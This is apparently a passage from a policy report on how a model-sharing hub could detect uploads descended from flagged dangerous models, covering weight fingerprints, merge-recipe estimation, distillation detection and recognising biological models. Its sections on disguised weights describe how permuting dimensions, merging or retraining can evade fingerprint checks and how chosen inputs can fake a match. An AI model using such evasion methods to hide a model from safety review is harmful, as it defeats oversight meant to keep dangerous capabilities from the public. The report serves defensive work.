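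P-values can help limit false matches. Comparing 2,400 uploads a day with 100 flagged models takes 240,000 comparisons. If the hub accepted only matches with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, chance would produce a false match about once in a century. Zhang and Goldstein found that they could set the threshold anywhere from 0.001 to 10⁻¹²⁵˒¹⁰⁵ without changing any of their classifications. A low p-value makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for a match, but the match could still come from a mislabelled reference file, a software error or two models that began with the same random values.

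A hub can also check a match before acting on it. It has both files, so it can compare the full weights and use a second method with different weaknesses. If the quick test matches 24 uploads a day, the full comparison means reading 24 files, which takes far less work than having people review 24 models. The hub can therefore use a lower threshold than modelDNA does. Bin Adil and Aamir chose to miss some descendants because they considered a false accusation the worst possible error. If a match only triggers another automated test, the hub can also follow up uploads that score between 0.50 and 0.90.

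Cosine similarity can't establish that an upload is only a quantized copy of a cleared model. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, one fine-tune had a cosine of 0.9998 with Llama-2-7B, and the tool classified it as a quantized copy. At 4 bits or fewer, rounding errors can be as large as the changes from a light fine-tune. Before extending the parent's clearance to the upload, the hub can quantize the parent with the same settings and check that the resulting file matches the upload exactly. If it doesn't match, the hub should treat the upload as a fine-tune.

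### The cost of checking every upload

Fingerprinting 2,400 uploads a day at two minutes each takes 80 machine-hours, so four ordinary computers running around the clock could keep up. Even at $1 per machine-hour, this would cost $80 a day, less than 1% of the example hub's review budget. The computers would read 240 to 720 gigabytes a day, compared with about 36 terabytes if every upload were a 7-billion-parameter model read in full. Larger models take longer, but many uploads have far fewer than 7 billion parameters, and the hub doesn't have to fetch its own files over the internet.

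Fingerprinting all 2.96 million models would take about 99,000 machine-hours, or 41 days on 100 machines. The fingerprints would fill about 4.4 terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. Whenever the hub flagged another model, it could then search the fingerprints for undeclared descendants without reopening the original files. The hub could also fingerprint the most downloaded models first.

### Separating descendants from imitators

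An ancestry test should score a distilled model low and a fine-tune high, even if the two give similar answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, August 2026) tests its method on both.

The method uses the way most language models process information. Each block of the network calculates a correction and adds it to the numbers passing through. One matrix, W_in, takes those numbers into the block, and another, W_out, brings the result back. Their product, M = W_out × W_in, is a square matrix of width d. Training tends to give M a strong component along the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because this happens in unrelated models too, Thakur and Khoury remove that component:

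E = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The method matches the blocks of the two models, calculates the cosine between the E matrices of each matched pair, and averages the results. In small GPT-2 models, removing the common component cut the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

For their main language-model test, Thakur and Khoury trained eight GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters on short children's stories. They used three of them in the final evaluation, which covered 21 parent-descendant pairs and 24 unrelated pairs.

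| Model compared with the original | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 0.999 |
| Fine-tune with an adapter merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30% to 70% of its weights removed | 0.937 |
| Distilled model | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 |

The distilled models agreed with their teachers on the most likely next token 79% of the time, 1.4 percentage points more often than independent models did. This is modest imitation, but the distilled models' low scores fit the theory because they started from fresh random weights. Plain cosine similarity also separated all the related and unrelated pairs in this test, so the newer method adds little for a hub checking undisguised uploads. Its main advantage is that it still works after some deliberate rearrangements of the weights.

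Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models of realistic size. Two chat models descended from it scored 0.995 and 0.996, while seven independent models with the same architecture scored below 0.001. CodeLlama, a descendant with a lot of extra training on code, scored only 0.336. A hub that treated anything under 0.5 as unrelated would have missed CodeLlama, even though it scored hundreds of times higher than any independent model.

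Thakur and Khoury therefore set the threshold at the highest score of any known independent model. With n such models, the test's p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is 12.5% for the seven in the Llama 2 comparison. The wide gap in scores suggests that the real error rate is much lower, but seven models are too few to confirm this.

### Telling parent from child

All these similarity scores are symmetric, so they show that two models are related but not which came first. This matters little if the flagged model is an original base. But if the flagged model is a fine-tune that added expert knowledge of pathogens to a harmless base, it will closely match both that base and thousands of the base's other fine-tunes that were never trained on the dangerous data.

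Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, a September paper, work out the direction by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. For models A and B and a witness W, they calculate:

overlap(A; B, W) = cos(B − A, W − A)

B − A and W − A are the weight changes that would turn A into B and W. If A is the parent and B and W are separate fine-tunes of it, these changes usually point in unrelated directions, so their overlap (cosine similarity) is close to 0. The changes that would turn B into A and W overlap more, because both include undoing B's fine-tuning. If the two fine-tunes changed the weights by the same amount in perpendicular directions, the overlap from B would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The rule is to choose the model with the lower overlap as the parent.

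Li and colleagues tested the rule on 176 language models from 16 families, relying on the ancestry uploaders had declared. With one witness per decision, the rule picked the right parent 95.3% of the time. Two earlier methods, which use a single statistic from each model, were right 76.9% and 74.4% of the time. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the rule's accuracy to 99.4%, and a version based on singular values reached 100%. The evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

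The rule is less reliable when a fine-tune has changed much less than the witness, or when the two have changed in similar ways. Of the 73 errors, 34 came from one family of very small models. The method also needs a witness from the same family, so it can't be used if the hub has only the two models. It also requires knowing already that the models are related. To establish that, Li and colleagues tried an existing method that compares models' outputs. It found 146 of 160 descendants and made one false match in 2,400 unrelated pairs, but it requires running every model.

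For a new upload, the hub can often infer the direction from the dates, because a model that appeared after the flagged one is unlikely to be its parent. The dates don't show whether the upload is a child or a sibling of the flagged model, and the witness method is weaker at telling these apart. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on parent-child pairs and on siblings) was 82.4%.

If the hub has the common base, a more direct check seems possible. The hub can subtract the base's weights from both the flagged model and the upload, then compare the two sets of changes. In Li and colleagues' data, the average overlap measured from the parent was 0.023. A child of the flagged model should score much higher, because it inherits that model's changes and adds its own. If the child's own changes were equally large and pointed in an unrelated direction, the cosine would again be about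 0.71.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, by Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), takes another approach to false claims of parentage. It checks whether a fine-tune's responses to a set of test inputs have changed as the changes in its weights would predict. But the method needs the parent's initial random weights, which a hub will seldom have.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

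A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it can be to interpret a single similarity score. Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter language model, on 30 June. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The paper alleged that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Its main evidence was an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' standard-deviation curves, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output.

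Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day. The lab said it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

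How unusual a correlation of 0.927 is depends on the background distribution, which is the range of scores among unrelated models. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, which makes 0.927 unusual. But pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and twelve models make only 66 pairs, many of them sharing a model, which is too few to show how often two separately developed models would exceed 0.9. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with the background distribution, and that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. Their tool now reports the background distribution alongside every score.

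Each method needs its own baseline of scores for unrelated models. Even plain cosine similarity isn't always zero for them. Thakur and Khoury measured 0.089 between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independent model with the same architecture, and 0.158 between Llama 3 and Mistral. These scores are far above the 0.003 that modelDNA gave for an unrelated pair, perhaps because the two methods include different weights. A hub that used one method's threshold with another could make many errors.

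Other evidence in the dispute was also ambiguous. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team. The notice shows that Huawei used some of Qwen's code, and Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. But a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the model's weights. Yoon and colleagues also cited Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training as evidence that their fingerprint survives very long retraining, but this assumes that Pangu came from Qwen, which was the point in dispute. Zhang and Goldstein later listed Pangu among models of unclear origin and wrote that their method was not designed for making direct accusations.

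A hub can order a capability review without settling such a dispute. If Qwen2.5-14B were on the flagged list, a correlation of 0.927 would be more than enough reason to give Pangu a short review. The review would catch an undeclared descendant if Huawei were wrong, and if Huawei were right, the hub would have spent some money testing a large language model it might well have wanted to test anyway. Either way, the hub would decide whether to restrict Pangu based on what the model could do. The hub could tell the uploader privately that the weights were statistically consistent with descent from the flagged model and ask for an explanation. Publishing the match as proof of copying could badly damage a company or a hobbyist, and isn't necessary to protect anyone from a dangerous model.

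### Accidental failures

Uploads can escape these methods even if nobody is trying to hide anything, for example when a developer changes the number of layers. SOLAR-10.7B's developers duplicated layers of Mistral-7B, which increased the count from 32 to 48. modelDNA reported no match because it doesn't yet check whether layers match at different positions. MDIR compared each layer of one model with each layer of the other and found that SOLAR contained Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. That takes 1,536 layer comparisons for one pair of models, so a hub might reserve it for uploads that look suspicious for another reason.

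modelDNA also fails on some file formats. It can read safetensors and GGUF but not models published only in PyTorch's older .bin format, which excluded four of the 41 base models its developers wanted to include. It also can't unpack two common 4-bit formats, GPTQ and AWQ. Bin Adil and Aamir regard these as gaps in the software that more engineering could close. Adapters are a harder problem because they don't contain a full set of weights to fingerprint. If an adapter names no base, the hub can still use its tensor shapes to narrow down the possibilities.

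Small models are also harder to identify. Yoon and colleagues don't guarantee their method below one billion parameters, because smaller matrices give noisier standard deviations. More than half of the models downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 were below that size. Cosine similarity needs far fewer numbers to give a clear result, so it is the better choice for small models whose shapes haven't changed.

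No method can match an upload with a parent that is missing from the reference database. The 37 base models in modelDNA are enough to identify many popular families, but a hub needs fingerprints of every model on its flagged list, including fine-tunes and deleted models. It should also add fingerprints of dangerous models that have appeared only on other sites.

The hub should record "no match" separately from "could not compare". A "no match" result is some evidence that the upload doesn't descend from a flagged model, provided that the upload's layer count and shapes allowed a fair test. If the hub could not make the comparison, it has no such evidence and should not clear the upload on grounds of ancestry until it has a readable version, which it can get by converting the file itself or asking the uploader.

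## Handling merges, distilled models and disguised weights

Comparing an upload with one flagged model at a time works well for ordinary fine-tunes, but some uploads need other methods. A merge may only partly resemble each of its parents, and a distilled model contains none of its teacher's weights. An uploader can also disguise a fine-tune by altering its weights so that they no longer line up with the parent's.

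### Working out the recipe of a merge

According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, merging went from a niche technique to a mainstream part of language-model development in about two years. Most merges are weighted sums of models that share a base. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small Thai and financial models, gives the formula:

merge = λ₁W₁ + … + λₙWₙ = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + … + λₙ(Wₙ − B)

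W₁ to Wₙ are the parents' weights, B is the base's weights, and the shares λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, so a merge is the base plus a weighted sum of the changes each parent's fine-tuning made.

Some merging methods depart from this formula. One follows a curve between two models instead of a straight line, and another drops some of the changes at random. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that the formula is still a good approximation, because fine-tunes of one base are so close together that the curve is almost straight, and because the random omissions average out over many weights.

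The modelDNA tool samples the same positions in every model of a given shape, so a merge's sample mixes its parents' samples in the same proportions as the full weights. For example, if one weight is 0.520 in parent A, 0.490 in parent B and 0.508 in the merge, and the shares add up to 1, then A's share must be 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.520 + 0.4 × 0.490 = 0.508. Real merges don't fit this exactly, so the tool uses least squares to find the shares that give the smallest total squared error over about 500,000 sampled weights.

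Without the rule that shares add up to 1, many combinations would fit about equally well, because the parents are nearly identical (their cosines are typically 0.99 or higher). The rule lets the tool subtract the base from every model and fit only the differences:

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + βₙ(xₙ − x₀)

Here y is the sample from the upload, x₀ is the sample from the base, x₁ to xₙ are the samples from the candidate parents, and β₁ to βₙ are the estimated shares. Separate fine-tunes usually change the weights in unrelated directions, so the tool can tell those changes apart.

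### Tests on merges with published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on merges whose makers had published the recipe. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B, combines two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B in proportions that vary by layer. For the attention weights, the estimated shares correlated with the published ones at r = 0.999 and were never off by more than 0.048. The fit took about 200 seconds and used only fingerprints.

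Monarch-7B has three parents, with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, so its largest error was 0.011, yet it labelled the result ambiguous. To call something a merge, it requires a mixture to explain the upload much better than any single candidate does:

gain = 1 − (error left by the mixture ÷ error left by the best single candidate)

An exact merge scores close to 1, and NeuralPipe scored 0.78. An ordinary fine-tune can score about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little. The tool therefore requires a score of at least 0.30 to identify a merge, and Monarch fell short at 0.219. Its merging method had randomly dropped some of the parents' changes, which left noise that no mixture of the parents could reproduce. The changes in two of its parents were also highly correlated, at 0.987.

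The ambiguous label matters less to a hub than to someone trying to prove copying. The hub wants to know whether a flagged model contributed, and the estimated shares can be accurate even when the tool can't confirm a merge. If two candidates are too similar to tell apart, the hub can add their shares and treat both as relatives of the flagged model.

A parent missing from the candidate list is a more serious problem. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch alone, and the tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when Monarch was on the list. When the list included more distant ancestors but not Monarch, one grandparent got a share of 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than a merge recipe. The tool's initial scan doesn't suggest candidates, and it flags a possible merge only if the upload matches two different families. Most merges combine models from the same family, so the scan will often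 report only the family.

A hub can limit this problem by always including the shared base, the parents named on the card, the base's most popular fine-tunes, and every flagged model of the same shape. If the flagged model is the shared base, the fit is unnecessary because every merge of the base's fine-tunes is a descendant. The fit is useful when the flagged model is a fine-tune, but it can't handle merges that add or remove layers, which modelDNA rejects.

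### How large a share should trigger review

A merged model with only a small share of a flagged parent's weights may still have much of the parent's ability. Vicuna's weights differ from Llama-2-7B's by only about 5%, but the two models behave very differently. There is no simple rule for estimating ability from the share of weights, and further fine-tuning may strengthen an ability that merging has weakened.

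A flagged model's overall share of a merge can also be small when its share of some parts is large. If a merge took only four of its 32 layers from a flagged model, but took those four entirely, the average share would be 12.5%. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes merging only selected tensors, such as a mixture-of-experts model's experts, and taking the rest from one parent. The hub should estimate shares for each layer and type of tensor, which modelDNA can do, and act on the largest share.

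A hub might start by running a quick capability test on any merge in which a flagged parent's share exceeds 5% in any part of the model. The 5% threshold is well above the 1.1-point error in the Monarch test, though errors will be larger when the candidate list is incomplete. To check the threshold, the hub could merge the flagged model with a harmless relative at 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, then repeat the tests that led to the flag on each merge. Merging needs no training, so at $50 a test the check would cost about $200 per flagged model.

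A parent model that contributes very little to a merge may escape detection altogether. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) tested a fingerprint based on attention weights on LeaFBench, the set of models with known ancestry. The fingerprint classified 99.6% of cases correctly. Its main failure was a merge containing a very small amount of TinyLlama, which the other methods tested also missed. It easily matched a merge of three Mistral fine-tunes with each parent.

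### Distilled models

Comparing weights cannot identify a distilled model's teacher. If the student started from an existing model, the comparison will find that model instead. For example, DeepSeek used outputs from its large R1 model to train a smaller model that started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SELF measures a distance of 3.4 between the small model and the Qwen model, far below the threshold of 24 it uses to decide whether models are related. A hub that had flagged R1 and cleared the Qwen model would see from this comparison only a fine-tune of a harmless base.

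Behavioural methods run the models and compare what they do. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fed 200 samples from a question set to two models and recorded their activations, the numbers passing through the network, at one layer. For each model, REEF makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of samples, then centres the two tables and calculates the cosine between them. The tables are the same size whatever the width of the network, so REEF can compare models of different shapes. Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average similarity of 0.96 with it, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models.

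Later tests were much less favourable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 source models with a pool of 56. All 672 unrelated pairs had REEF scores above 0.5, the usual cutoff for a relationship, and their average was 0.73. Part of the problem is statistical. With 200 samples and 8,192 numbers per sample, even two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, and a corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. But seven unrelated trained models still averaged 0.69 with the correction. Replacing their weights with random ones lowered the average to 0.46, which suggests that training itself makes unrelated models more alike.

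REEF scores also depend on the test questions. Zhang, Xu and Zheng compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models and got scores of about 0.2 on the original question set, but around 0.6 to 0.7 on a set of film reviews. Tang and colleagues used the original set with newer models and got high scores, which conflicts with the earlier result. A hub would have to measure its own baseline before using any cutoff. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on a harder task, where the wrong answers included close relatives of the right parent. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 of 22 models and in the top three for 21.

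*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) compared models using only the text they produce. It gave each model the beginnings of 128 passages, sampled 32 short continuations of each, and measured how often two models gave the same continuation. It then used techniques from genetics to turn the results into family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models, and the trees largely matched the known families. The same measurements also predicted benchmark scores, so two models may be close because they have similar abilities rather than because one descends from the other. *LLM DNA* (2025) also used behaviour to find documented and undocumented relationships among 305 models.

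Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to establish which model came first. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and its descendants inherit some of this increase. The change between models f and m on a task is:

δ(f → m) = average log-probability under m − average log-probability under f

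If f is m's parent, δ should be clearly positive for the task that turned f into m and near zero for the rest. On 25 small family trees, the main version of the method found the right parent 74% of the time using the actual training examples and 56% using similar ones. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time on most of the trees. The method doesn't cover merges, and it requires a list of every task used for fine-tuning. In the same experiment, comparing weights recovered every link but not its direction. A hub has the weights, so it should compare those first.

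### Finding the teacher

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, address distillation directly. They take text written by each possible teacher and measure how much more probable it became between an earlier version of the student and the finished model:

score = average log-probability under the student − average log-probability under the earlier version

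The candidate with the highest score is most likely the teacher. In controlled tests with 19 students and four possible teachers, this method identified the right teacher almost perfectly. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven real models that developers had trained on R1's outputs. A hub could compare weights to find the model that the student started from, then use that model as the earlier version.

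Deciding whether distillation had happened was harder. A threshold that was right in 85.5% of the controlled cases was right in only 53.6% of the real ones, little better than chance. The method also failed completely when Rawat and colleagues had only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning. This would be a serious problem with a closed teacher whose reasoning is hidden, but a hub can generate complete outputs, including the reasoning, from a flagged open model.

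A teacher's developer can make detection easier by watermarking the teacher's output, using a secret key to steer word choices and leave a faint statistical pattern. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 students of a watermarked teacher. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of students with the easiest watermark setting and 45% with the hardest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier method. Further training on clean text weakened the signal in the student's output. The method needs the secret key, so the hub would have to ask the developer to run the test. It also helps little with open teachers, since anyone running one can leave the watermark off.

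| Method | What the hub needs | Work for each upload |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | Activations from both models | 200 short inputs |
| PhyloLM | Text output | 4,096 short queries, about 82,000 tokens |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities for chosen text, and the fine-tuning tasks | 100 examples per task |
| Rawat and colleagues | Probabilities from the student and an earlier version, and text from each possible teacher | About 200 passages per teacher, read by both models |
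| Chang and colleagues | Text output and the teacher's secret key | Answers to a set of test prompts |

All these methods require the hub to load and run the upload, which is much more work than reading a fingerprint. Once the upload is running, the hub can test it directly for dangerous knowledge. A distilled model that learned only its teacher's writing style may be harmless, and an independent model with the same dangerous knowledge is just as worrying as a distilled one. Behavioural lineage is therefore most useful for choosing which resource-intensive tests to run. For instance, if an upload seems to have learned from a model the hub flagged for hacking, reviewers should start with the long hacking tasks.

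### Disguised weights

Some changes to a model's weights leave its outputs the same. The simplest is to reorder its internal dimensions consistently, like rearranging the columns of a spreadsheet and updating every formula that refers to them. This needs no training, but it can hide a copy from a direct comparison of weights. In tests by Tang and colleagues, reordering Llama-3.1-8B reduced its cosine similarity with the original to 0.04, about what an unrelated model would score.

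Singular values don't depend on the order of the dimensions, so SELF uses them together with eigenvalues. Zhang, Xu and Zheng made two kinds of changes to a small model that don't affect its output. The fingerprint moved by less than 0.03, while unrelated models in their main test were at least 34 apart.

They also tried to retrain Llama-2-7B to escape the fingerprint, and measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. They treated a perplexity of 60 or more as unacceptable, since much older and simpler models do better. Even after retraining badly damaged the model, its distance from the original stayed below 17. When they tried to make it resemble an unrelated Qwen model instead, perplexity on one test rose as high as 4,071, but the fingerprint still clearly matched Llama. Removing a quarter of the model's structure pushed perplexity past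 60 without hiding that the model came from Llama.

These results probably overstate SELF's reliability a little, because Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose the threshold of 24 partly for its accuracy on LeaFBench, the benchmark they then reported results on. A slightly stricter threshold would have missed one heavily pruned descendant of Llama-2-7B, which had a distance of 23.3.

Tang and colleagues designed a fingerprint called TrFP that follows a model's activations through the network. For each of 200 test inputs, it records how much each layer changes the activations, how that amount differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activations have moved in total. At a cutoff of 0.5, it correctly classified all 98 related pairs of models and all 672 unrelated pairs. It also still worked after reordering, pruning, quantization and merging.

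In a harder test, Tang and colleagues retrained two models to evade TrFP, assuming the attacker knew the method but not the hub's test inputs. On the attacker's own inputs, the models looked completely unlike their parents, but on the hub's private inputs their similarity stayed above 0.5 throughout. Stronger attempts increasingly damaged the models' performance but reduced similarity little further. A hub that uses TrFP should therefore keep its test inputs secret. The hub would also have to run each upload, so TrFP makes more sense as a second check than as a scan of everything.

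A hub also guards against false accusations when it chooses the inputs itself. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for inputs that would make two unrelated models look alike under one version of HuRef, and raised the models' similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either one. A company could use such a result to get a competitor's model flagged. The hub should repeat any outside comparison with its own inputs or with a method that reads only the weights.

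In both studies, the same people invented the fingerprint and designed the attacks on it, and a determined opponent might do better. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that determined evasion has defeated fingerprints researchers once thought robust.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robustness, meaning that a fingerprint survives changes to the model, from reliability, meaning that unrelated models don't share it. Tang and colleagues' results show why a hub has to measure both. At a cutoff of 0.5, REEF matched every related pair but also every unrelated pair, so it couldn't tell them apart.

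### How much effort each takes

Merging takes the least effort because it needs only ordinary software and no training, though diluting a flagged model may also weaken the ability that made it dangerous. Disguising weights by reordering them takes more programming but little computing power, and it keeps the model's full ability. AI coding agents can do much of that programming, so a hub shouldn't count on a lack of skill to deter people. Distillation takes the most effort because the uploader has to collect a large amount of the teacher's output and train a model on it. Even so, the extra training for Qwythos-9B, the small model trained on Claude's output, would have taken roughly 15 hours on one chip. Retraining a model to escape a robust fingerprint damaged the model in the published tests.

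A hub can use this ranking to help decide where to spend money first. It can check for merges and reordering using stored fingerprints, which costs very little per upload. For distilled models, it has to rely mainly on capability tests.

### When the signals disagree

An ordinary fine-tune usually scores high on both cosine similarity and singular values, while an unrelated model scores low on both. If an upload scores low on cosine similarity but high on singular values, somebody may have rearranged a known model's weights to disguise it. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports this combination as an anomaly, and a hub can use it as a trigger for review.

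Many legitimate changes also produce weights that match another model's on singular values but not on cosine similarity. For example, a tool that didn't undo the reordering in Llama-type GGUF files would flag thousands of ordinary quantized copies. Pruning can have the same effect, as it did when the Sheared-Llama models were compared with Llama-2-7B.

Merges can cause a different mismatch, between two estimates of how much each parent model contributed. modelDNA makes one estimate from the large tensors and another from the small lists of scaling factors and biases. For NeuralPipe, the estimates disagreed because the published recipe specifies different proportions for the small lists. The hub could learn this from the recipe without asking anyone.

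Before sending a mismatch to a person, the hub should undo any known format conversion and compare the weights again. If the uploader says the model is a pruned or converted copy, the hub can check whether its shapes and format fit that description. If no known conversion explains the mismatch, the hub can use MDIR, which searches for the rotation or reordering that best lines up two models. A close match with a flagged model after reordering would be strong evidence that the upload descends from that model, and would justify an immediate capability test. The uploader may have used an unfamiliar conversion program, so a match would not prove bad intent, and the hub should ask for an explanation while the test runs.

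## Identifying biological and other scientific models

Biological models learn from protein sequences, genomes or laboratory measurements. Most help with ordinary research, such as designing drugs or predicting a protein's shape, but a few could help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous. To find those few, a hub needs a trigger based on subject matter. Comparing weights can only link an upload to a model the hub already knows, so it won't find a new biological model that a university group has trained from scratch, and a size threshold will usually miss one too.

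### Why size is a poor guide in biology

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024. Its researchers searched for scientific papers, used language models to filter about 34,000 candidates, and checked 72 notable models by hand. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, is among the largest, with 40 billion. A rule requiring review only for original models above 10 billion parameters would therefore leave most of them unreviewed.

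Training compute is no better as a guide. Estimates exist for only a small subset of the models and run from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so even the special threshold of 10²³ in the revoked US order would have caught only the largest. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits the field more than a shortage of computing power. GovAI's earlier *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* left open whether compute predicts what these models can do. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) reports that larger models don't consistently beat smaller ones in several classes of biological model. According to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), specialised tools still outperform large general-purpose biological models on particular tasks, though fine-tuning may close the gap.

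Training data can make a large difference even when model size stays the same. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two models whose developers left out viral data. The protein model ESM3 did worse on virus-related tests without viral proteins in its training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Other researchers later recovered part of the ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on some of the missing data.

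Given that last experiment, reviewers who clear a base model because its developers removed the dangerous data can't extend the clearance to its fine-tunes. Any fine-tune may have been trained on that data, so the hub has to ask about each one's own training data.

Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database had a documented risk assessment, and 3.2% had any safeguard. Frontier language models account for over half of those with safeguards, and excluding them lowers the share with safeguards to 1.4%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a separate survey of 375 biological tools that found safeguards in 3% of them.

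### Recognising a biological model

A hub can look for several signs that an upload is a biological model. They differ in how easily the uploader can remove them.

| Sign | Where the hub finds it | What removing it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tag or description | Model card | Deleting a line of text | Unlabelled uploads |
| Named training dataset | Model card or linked paper | Deleting a line of text | Private or unnamed data |
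| Vocabulary of amino acids or nucleotides | Tokenizer and weight-file header | Changing how the model reads its input | Models that read atomic positions or plain bytes |
| Architecture made for biology | Configuration file and tensor names | Rewriting the files and the code that loads them | Models that reuse a general design |
| Descent from a biological base | Weight comparison | Changing the weights substantially | Models trained from scratch |

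Of the 1,009 models with information about training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. Another 93 used UniProt, a catalogue of proteins, 69 used ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A hub that checked for only these four names would identify at most 36% of the 1,009 models, and fewer if any model used more than one, so it would need a much longer list.

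A model's vocabulary is often a more reliable sign. ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, has only 33 entries, made up of 25 capital letters that stand for amino acids or for uncertainty about them, two punctuation marks, and six special markers. A general language model usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, most of them words and pieces of words. The weight file's header also shows the vocabulary size, because the embedding matrix has one row per entry.

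A small vocabulary doesn't prove that a model is biological, because some speech recognisers spell words letter by letter and have vocabularies of about 30 entries. The hub therefore has to check the entries. A vocabulary for spelling English needs a J and a way to separate words, and the vocabulary of ESM-2, a protein model, has neither.

The vocabularies of genome models vary more. Some have an entry for each of the four DNA bases, and others have entries for short runs of bases. The 4⁶ = 4,096 possible runs of six, for example, are easy to recognise. But Evo 2 reads its input one byte at a time, and its vocabulary could serve equally well for English. Protein design tools that work on the positions of atoms may have no text vocabulary. In these cases, the hub has to rely on the architecture, the accompanying code and the description.

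Tracing descent from known base models identifies few biological models. Of the 1,196 models in the database, 253 are fine-tunes of an existing model, and 58 of those come from ESM-2. The next most common bases are ProtBERT, with 15 fine-tunes, and AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2, with 7 each. Fingerprints of all four would identify 87 models, which is about a third of the fine-tunes but only 7% of the database. The fingerprints are still useful because they work on uploads with an empty model card.

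Epoch AI's database is a useful starting point for a list of biological bases, but it has gaps. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) could not find ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein design tool, in the database while working on *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short project from a weekend research event. A search that starts from papers will also miss models without papers, which may be most of the models on a hub.

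If the files don't show whether a model was trained on biological data, the hub can run it on ordinary protein or DNA sequences with some letters hidden. A model trained on such sequences will predict the hidden letters better than chance. The test needs little hardware because most of these models are small, and it doesn't depend on anything the uploader has written.

### General language models with biological skills

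A general language model can contain a great deal of biological knowledge without showing any of these signs. If somebody fine-tunes an open chat model on virology papers, the result still has an English vocabulary and a general-purpose architecture and base model. Only the model card, which the uploader writes, might mention biology.

Even a model made for biological data can look like an ordinary language model. In 2025, Google described a model that had produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave. It was a version of Gemma, the company's general open language model, so a hub could not have identified it as a biological model from its base model or vocabulary. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, which it built for biology and drug discovery and offers only to approved customers. A check for biological vocabulary would also miss an open model of the same kind.

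Language models can be very capable at computational work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a study in which novices attempted eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On another benchmark, every language-model agent tested did better than the median human expert. In the laboratory trial that METR describes, the benefit was much smaller, so the results support concern about digital work more than about physical work.

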